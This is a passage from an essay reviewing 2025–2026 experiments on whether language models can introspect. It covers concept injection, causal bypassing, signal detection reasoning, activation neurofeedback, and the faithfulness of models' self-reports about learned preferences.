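*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes a problem with all experiments of this kind. The intervention that creates a state may also cause the correct report directly, rather than through that state. Suppose a hypnotist makes a man afraid of dogs and also instructs him to say so. His report will be accurate, and it will appear and disappear with the hypnosis, but he may never have noticed his fear. Likewise, training a model to take risks could also train it to describe itself as a risk-taker.

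Morris and Plunkett think that naming an injected concept is open to this objection, because a pattern for bread could easily make a model write "bread". They initially thought that detecting the injection was not, since bread has nothing to do with injections. A reader of their post then suggested that the injection might incline the model to mention bread, and that saying "yes", it detects an injection, might be the easiest way to lead up to the word. Similarly, a playwright who has bet that he can work "aardvark" into a scene where a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks if he feels anything might have the patient say yes, so that the patient can then say he sees an aardvark.

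Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could now mention bread after either answer, but it still detected 18 per cent of the injections. This counts against the playwright explanation, although that explanation could still account for some of the original "yes" answers. With only 50 trials, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 31 per cent.

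In smaller models, apparent detection of injections may be only a bias toward answering "yes." *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more inclined to answer "yes" to everything, including whether humans can breathe underwater, and that this fully explained its apparent ability to detect them. Lindsey's control questions make that explanation unlikely for Claude.

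Another of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles the one in which people took credit for stopping a cursor on a swan. He forced a model to begin a reply with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually said it was an accident. But when he injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations before the forced word, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the forced word had no similar effect.

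Lindsey takes this as evidence that the model consults its earlier intentions, but the similar result with the swan was evidence for self-interpretation. The right description depends on what Lindsey planted. If the pattern was an intention to say "bread", the model was using the state it reported, but if it was only a thought about bread, the model was using one state as evidence of another. Lindsey took his patterns from moments when the model was about to talk about the word, so they may well have contained some of each.

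### Detecting something without knowing what

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking the model about it. The text was the same in every case, so the model could succeed only by using traces of its earlier activations. When the researchers only asked the question, the probability that the model would answer "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. When they added a document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, these probabilities rose to 39.9 and 0.8 per cent.

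According to signal detection theory, if the document had only lowered the model's criterion for saying "yes", an increase in false alarms from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent should have raised correct detections to only about 1 per cent. The document must have helped the model to use information it wasn't using before.

The same reasoning gives a different result for *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026). According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, suppressing the activity associated with refusals in Gemma3-27B increased detections in that study from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A lower criterion for reporting an injection could fully explain both increases. If the model could tell trials with an injection from trials without one equally well before and after the change, its original false alarm rate would have been about 0.1 per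 cent, which is easy to mistake for zero.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried to read the model's inner layers by translating each layer's activations into words as if it were the last layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent about four layers before the end and then fell sharply. When they asked which of nine concepts they had injected, a layer near the end carried 0.61 bits of information about the answer without the explanatory document, 1.05 bits with it, and 1.66 bits with the most helpful prompt. Identifying the concept perfectly would take log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. With the most helpful prompt, that layer identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

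However, information in a layer is not a report, just as a brain scan that reveals someone's decision doesn't show how she knows of it. The model's answers also depended on prompts in ways that are hard to reconcile with a reliable inner monitor. Falsely telling it that the researchers had retrained it worked about as well as telling it the truth. For a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that models can report interventions on particular concepts, not that models monitor their own thoughts.

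*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated Lindsey's detection result in two much larger open models. According to Macar and colleagues' summary, the models could detect that something was abnormal but often named the wrong concept. This is rather like Gopnik's vague "Cartesian buzz", from which a model couldn't learn that it is thinking about bread.

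Models that detect injections may not even recognize the abnormality as internal. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite evidence that such models can't reliably distinguish injections from matching changes to the text they are reading. A process that responds equally to odd thoughts and odd sentences might be useful, but it wouldn't be a way of learning about a mind as opposed to the world.

### Control without report

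*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition of privileged access. A model has privileged access to a quantity if it can access the quantity because its internal states encode it, and an observer who knows only the model's input and output text cannot reliably recover it. The definition concerns what Byrne calls peculiar access. It excludes judging temperature from the style of a sentence.

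Their experiment tests whether models can control such a quantity. In human neurofeedback, a person watches a circle whose size depends on her brain activity, and learns to enlarge it without knowing which activity matters. Aoki and colleagues told four models to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximize the score they received after each turn. A separate program calculated the score from the model's activations, for example by rewarding those typical of positive sentences or those typical of negative ones.

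The researchers made 120 comparisons across models, layers, types of sentence and measures. The two scoring rules differed significantly in the expected direction in 45 of them, but all the effects were small. These significant differences were most common for positive and negative sentences (24 of 40 comparisons) and least common for true and false statements (8 of 40).

Forty-five is far more than chance would produce, but the models may not have needed access to their activations, because they also read the scores as text. If a sentence's activations are already slightly positive, one rule gives it high scores and the other gives it low ones. A long run of high scores might then make the activations more positive, much as praise can improve someone's mood. A complete failure wouldn't have shown that the models can't introspect either, because a person can know that he wants a cup of tea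 without being able to stop wanting it.

### Tracing a report to its cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) address causal bypassing by examining how a model produces its reports. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with random preferences about five features of a product. A character called Gregor Samsa might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and very little about its price. The training data never stated these preferences. In separate conversations, they asked the model how much weight each character gave to each feature.

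They call a report faithful if it matches the preferences that the model's choices reveal. Early in training, the model's choices already correlated strongly with the intended preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The model must have acquired some connection between what it had learned about choosing and what it wrote about the characters.

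To find out whether choices and reports had a common source, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models on new characters. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported faithfully. The researchers measured how much each part of what a model had learned in this training contributed to its choices and to its reports. On a scale where 1 means that the same parts contributed in the same proportions, similarity averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the others, a difference of 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36).

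This is good evidence against a complete bypass, because the faithful reports depended partly on the same learned information as the choices. But with a value of 0.34, the two tasks may also depend on much that they don't share. It is also unclear whether the reports are about the model's own mind. The model may have learned that Gregor Samsa hates noise, and used this both to choose his washing machine and to describe his tastes. A novelist who knows her characters well can do the same without introspecting.

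*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) tries to prevent bypassing by changing how models learn to report internal signals. It finds that the components that detect anomalies also help to report signals the model produces itself, so experiments with injected thoughts may reveal something about more ordinary states. The results don't settle whether models have privileged access without such training. The paper suggests testing this by training a different model to predict the first one's responses. This would add Binder's comparison with another model to a test that already checks where the reports come from.
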